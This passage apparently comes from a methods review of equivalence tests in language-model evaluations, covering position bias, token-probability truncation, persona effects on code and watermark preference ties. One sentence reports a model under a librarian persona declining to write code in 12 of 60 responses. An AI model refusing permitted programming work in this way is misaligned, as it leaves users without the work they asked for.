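| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −0.85 |

"Waterfall" comes second in cells 1 and 4, which average 0.20, and first in cells 2 and 3, which average 0.80. The position effect is half the difference, (0.20 − 0.80)/2 = −0.30 nats. A negative value means that the model favours the first document. The other three contrasts combine the same four numbers with different signs:

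- The word preference is (1.25 + 1.75 − 0.15 − 0.85)/4 = 0.50, a lean towards "Waterfall" whichever document recommends it.
- The framing effect is (1.25 + 1.75 + 0.15 + 0.85)/4 = 1.00, a lean towards whatever the update recommends. This is the content effect.
- The residual is (1.25 − 1.75 − 0.15 + 0.85)/4 = 0.05, the extent to which the word preference depends on which document comes first. This is the study's check for leaks between the factors, and it should be close to zero.

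An order-only swap would average cells 1 and 2, and that average, 1.50, includes the word preference. In a pilot without counterbalancing, word preferences created a spurious swing of 1.58 nats, though Fitch says the pilot data did not meet the study's own standards.

### Ten wordings against one margin

Fitch chose 15 word pairs by hand and excluded two. One contained a word that took two tokens, and the other had a residual of 0.60 nats in one version of the prompt, above the limit of 0.50. The prompt had ten versions, which varied the documents' headings, their sentences and the number of times a phrase such as "is Agile" appeared. Six versions take four prompts per pair. The other four take eight, because their differently worded sentences can go with either document. Each pair therefore takes 56 prompts. The study ran the model 784 times, which is 14 × 56, so the total includes the pair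 that failed the residual check.

The intervals come from a bootstrap that resamples whole word pairs.

| Headings | Sentences | Repeated phrase | Position effect (nats) | 90% interval | Against 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Identical | 2 | −0.485 | −0.592 to −0.318 | Beyond |
| Neutral | Identical | 0 | −0.884 | −1.044 to −0.735 | Beyond |
| Neutral | Different | 1 | −0.377 | −0.478 to −0.252 | Beyond |
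| Neutral | Different | 0 | −0.635 | −0.854 to −0.478 | Beyond |
| Framed | Identical | 2 | −0.679 | −0.822 to −0.543 | Beyond |
| Framed | Identical | 0 | −0.569 | −0.713 to −0.452 | Beyond |
| Framed | Different | 1 | −0.172 | −0.262 to −0.082 | Undecided |
| Framed | Different | 0 | −0.482 | −0.586 to −0.366 | Beyond |
| Framed | Framed too | 2 | −0.205 | −0.293 to −0.091 | Undecided |
| Framed | Framed too | 0 | −0.265 | −0.394 to −0.159 | Beyond |

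The model favoured the first document in all ten versions. A lean equal to the margin would make an otherwise indifferent model pick the first document's word 53.7% of the time. The measured leans would make it do so between 54.3% and 70.8% of the time.

No version passed the equivalence test. As Fitch points out, that doesn't prove the effects are large. The eight intervals that lie wholly beyond −0.15 are stronger evidence, because each amounts to passing a minimum-effect test. With those wordings, the lean towards the first document exceeds the study's own margin for a negligible effect. In the two inconclusive versions, the intervals exclude zero, so the direction of the lean is clear, but its size could be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.29 nats.

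The last of the eight is the weakest. Its 95% interval ends at −0.137, so it would be undecided under Isager and Fitzgerald's stricter rule for minimum effects. Ordinary bootstrap intervals from 13 items are also about 11% too narrow when the effects are normal, and Fitch's version of the bootstrap corrects mainly for skewness, not for this narrowness. Widening the interval on which the result passed to compensate would make it cross −0.15. The other seven pass under the stricter rule and with widened intervals.

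### What 13 hand-picked pairs can support

The bootstrap treats the 13 pairs as a random sample of similar pairs. But Fitch chose them so that either word would be a plausible answer, and all are English project-management terms. The intervals therefore apply only to pairs chosen by the same criteria and given to one model in one question format with two short documents. They don't show how Gemma handles conflicting documents in general, and Fitch doesn't claim that they do.

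Wording adds more uncertainty than the choice of pairs. The ten position effects average −0.48 nats with a standard deviation of 0.23, while the standard error within a version is usually below 0.1. Fitch concludes that the size of the position effect is a property of the prompt template, not of the model, which is the most useful result for other evaluators. But the fivefold range may be somewhat exaggerated. The largest effect comes from identical sentences, which allow only one arrangement, and the smallest comes from different sentences, where the study averaged over two arrangements. Fitch acknowledges that this averaging could have shrunk the smaller figure.

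Two of the study's checks are weaker than they look. In the last version in the table, the word preference averages +0.003 nats and the residual +0.011, which Fitch takes as proof that vocabulary bias cancelled and nothing leaked. But the choice of which word in a pair counts as positive is arbitrary, so strong preferences in different pairs could cancel out. The crossing removes word preference from the framing and position effects whatever this average is. Fitch's limits for each pair, 2.0 nats for word preference and 0.50 for the residual, are better checks because opposite signs can't cancel within a pair. Another check, that the documents' roles had no unintended effect, failed in five of the eight versions where it applied.

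The study did not test the content effect against the margin. In the last version, the framing effect was 1.054 nats (95% interval 0.907 to 1.258), so it would easily have passed a minimum-effect test at 0.15. That result would apply to the heading and the sentences together, because both carried the framing and the study did not vary them separately.

### Missing token probabilities

Interfaces that return token probabilities often list only the 20 or so most likely tokens. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests whether leaving out the rest matters when a model answers four-option questions. Its main outcome is calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

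The audit first bounds how much omitting a letter can raise the confidence. Suppose the four letters' shares of their total probability are 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, and the interface omits the last. Rescaling the other three to sum to 1 raises the first from 0.90 to 0.909. In general, if the omitted share is *m*, a confidence of *p* becomes *p*/(1 − *m*), a rise of *pm*/(1 − *m*). Since *p* can't exceed 1 − *m*, the rise can't exceed *m*.

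The empirical part uses a preregistered margin of 0.02 in calibration error and a paired bootstrap, which resamples questions while keeping each question's full and truncated results together. All four self-hosted models passed, with differences of at most 0.00006. *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities* (Sneiderman, 2026) appears to describe the same work, since the methods and several figures match. Sneiderman cut lists of about 99,000 tokens to various lengths and found that five tokens were enough for multiple-choice questions.

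The differences were more than 300 times smaller than the margin, so any reasonable margin would have given the same verdict. The bound also explains why the result should hold for other models that put nearly all their probability on the listed letters. However, the bound applies to probabilities, not log-odds. If the less likely of two codes has a probability of one in a million and the interface omits it, the other code's probability hardly changes, but its log-odds go from 13.8 nats to infinity, so an evaluator who averages log-odds still needs both codes in the list.

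On 198 graduate-level science questions, the audit compared three pairs of measurement conditions using the Brier score (the average squared gap between confidence and correctness) and a margin of 0.015. All three comparisons were inconclusive. In one, which changed the sampling temperature, the interval excluded zero, so the data showed a difference but not whether it was large enough to matter. By contrast, switching the formula that combines several tokens' probabilities into one confidence score changed calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29, at least seven times the margin used for truncation.

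### A stricter interval and too few responses

Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, tested whether a fictional biography in the prompt changes the code that a model writes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each completed 12 programming tasks five times under four prompts: no persona, two software engineers and a research librarian. The researchers predicted in their preregistration that the engineer personas would not change the code's correctness. They would accept this prediction if the 95% interval for Cohen's *d* lay inside ±0.3.

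Using a 95% confidence interval instead of the usual 90% means running each one-sided test at the 2.5% level instead of 5%. This halves the maximum rate of wrongly concluding equivalence, but it requires about 23% more items to keep the same 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero.

| Model and engineer | *d* for correctness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, thorough | −0.28 | −0.66 to 0.10 |
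| Opus, minimalist | −0.17 | −0.65 to 0.31 |
| GPT-5.5, thorough | −0.12 | −0.47 to 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5, minimalist | −0.12 | −0.48 to 0.24 |

Salomon and colleagues correctly call all four results inconclusive. Every interval extends more than 0.3 on each side of its estimate, so even an estimate of exactly zero would not have shown equivalence. This was predictable from the design, which had 60 responses per prompt from each model. If responses were independent, the interval could fit inside the margin only with about 86, and an 80% chance of showing equivalence would require about 234. Using a 90% interval would have reduced the 234 to 191, but the four results would still have been inconclusive.

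The responses weren't independent either, because they came from only 12 tasks. The main analysis found that personas affected correctness differently in the two models, with *p* = 4 × 10⁻⁸. When the researchers treated each task as a group, *p* rose to 0.12. They report this as an exploratory check that doesn't replace or overturn the preregistered analysis.

With the librarian persona, Opus's average correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67 (*d* = −0.81), and the interval was entirely beyond the margin. Opus often replied that it was not a programmer, and it wrote no code in 12 of 60 responses. GPT-5.5's results for the same persona were inconclusive.

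### Ties in the denominator

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise text from a particular model. To see whether people noticed any loss of quality, three annotators compared watermarked and plain answers to each of 6,000 questions in five languages. By majority vote, the watermarked answer won 643 times, the plain one 620 times, and 4,737 pairs were ties.

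The equivalence test used a margin of 5 percentage points on the difference between the two win rates, with ties counted in the denominator of each rate.

| Calculation | Estimate (points) | 90% interval (points) | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in win rates, all 6,000 pairs | +0.4 | −0.6 to +1.4 | Yes |
| Difference in win rates, 1,263 decided pairs | +1.8 | −2.8 to +6.4 | Undecided |
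| Watermarked share of decided pairs, minus 50 | +0.9 | −1.4 to +3.2 | Yes |

The first row is the published result. The other two rows exclude ties and express the remaining counts as a full gap and as a half-effect. Only the half-effect passes the equivalence test.

Sander and colleagues argue that ties belong in the test because they are direct evidence that people saw no difference, which is reasonable if the question is whether users would notice the watermark. With ties included, the test keeps its 5% error rate only for a claim about all pairs. With 79% ties, a gap of 5 points over all pairs corresponds to a 62:38 split among the decided ones. If the true split there were 60:40, a study of this size would still find equivalence about 38% of the time. At 55:45, it would do so almost every time. The published test therefore gives very little protection to a reader who wants to know which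 answer people prefer when they have a preference.

The 706 ties in which the three annotators gave three different verdicts are also doubtful, because the annotators did not agree that the answers were equal. The published test found equivalence in every language except Arabic, where the interval reached 5.2 points. Without those 706 ties, the Japanese interval would also reach 5.2 points.

An evaluator who offers a model a neutral answer faces the same decision. The preregistration should say whether the margin applies to all replies or only to those in which the model chooses one of the other options.

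### The margins side by side

None of the studies below applies an equivalence test to a model's content preference after fully crossing the nuisance factors. Fitch's study crosses the factors and sets a margin, but it tests the effect of position. The others test calibration, code, or people's judgements. A published example may exist, but it would be an exception.

| Study | Unit | Scale | Margin | Reason given | Fixed in advance? | Verdict |
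|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch | Word pair | Nats, half-effect | 0.15 | None | Not stated | Equivalent in none of ten versions |
| *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* | Question | Calibration error | 0.02 | None in the abstract | Yes, preregistered | Equivalent in all four models |
| Salomon and colleagues | Response | Cohen's *d* | 0.3 | A citation only | Yes, preregistered | Correctness with engineer personas inconclusive |
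| Sander and colleagues | Pair of answers | Gap in win rates, ties included | 5 points | None | Not stated | Equivalent overall and in four of five languages |
| *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* | Rating | Five-point scale | 0.25 | Stricter than half a standard deviation (0.44) | Yes, by its own account | Equivalent |

Most of these reports are weakest in justifying their margins, and the reasons they give aren't always good. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), which compares exam questions from different sources, uses 0.2 standard deviations because convention treats smaller differences as trivial. It rejects 0.1 because that would need impractically large samples, which is a reason based only on resources. *Response drift across frontier large language models* justifies its 5-point margin by citing the gap of 30 to 48 points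 between better and worse groups of models. That gap comes from the study's own results, so the margin is not independent of the data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* comes closer to setting its margin for a reason. The margin of 5 points is also the study's threshold for a preference-based effect, so a finding of equivalence rules out any effect large enough to count as one. According to the paper, equivalence would still be compatible with an effect at the threshold, but strictly, the test excludes an effect of 5 points and allows one of 4.9.

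Another way to judge a margin is to test it on a difference already believed to be real. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* uses a negative control, a differently designed model whose prediction error was 0.033 lower than the best comparison model's, with a 90% interval from 0.025 to 0.041. The paper concludes that its test is sensitive enough because the interval excludes zero. But against the paper's own margins, the control's difference is meaningful at 0.02, undecided at 0.03 and negligible at 0.05, so the control would also have passed as equivalent at the widest margin. An evaluator of preferences could run the same check by including a few items with a small known preference and confirming that they fail the equivalence test.
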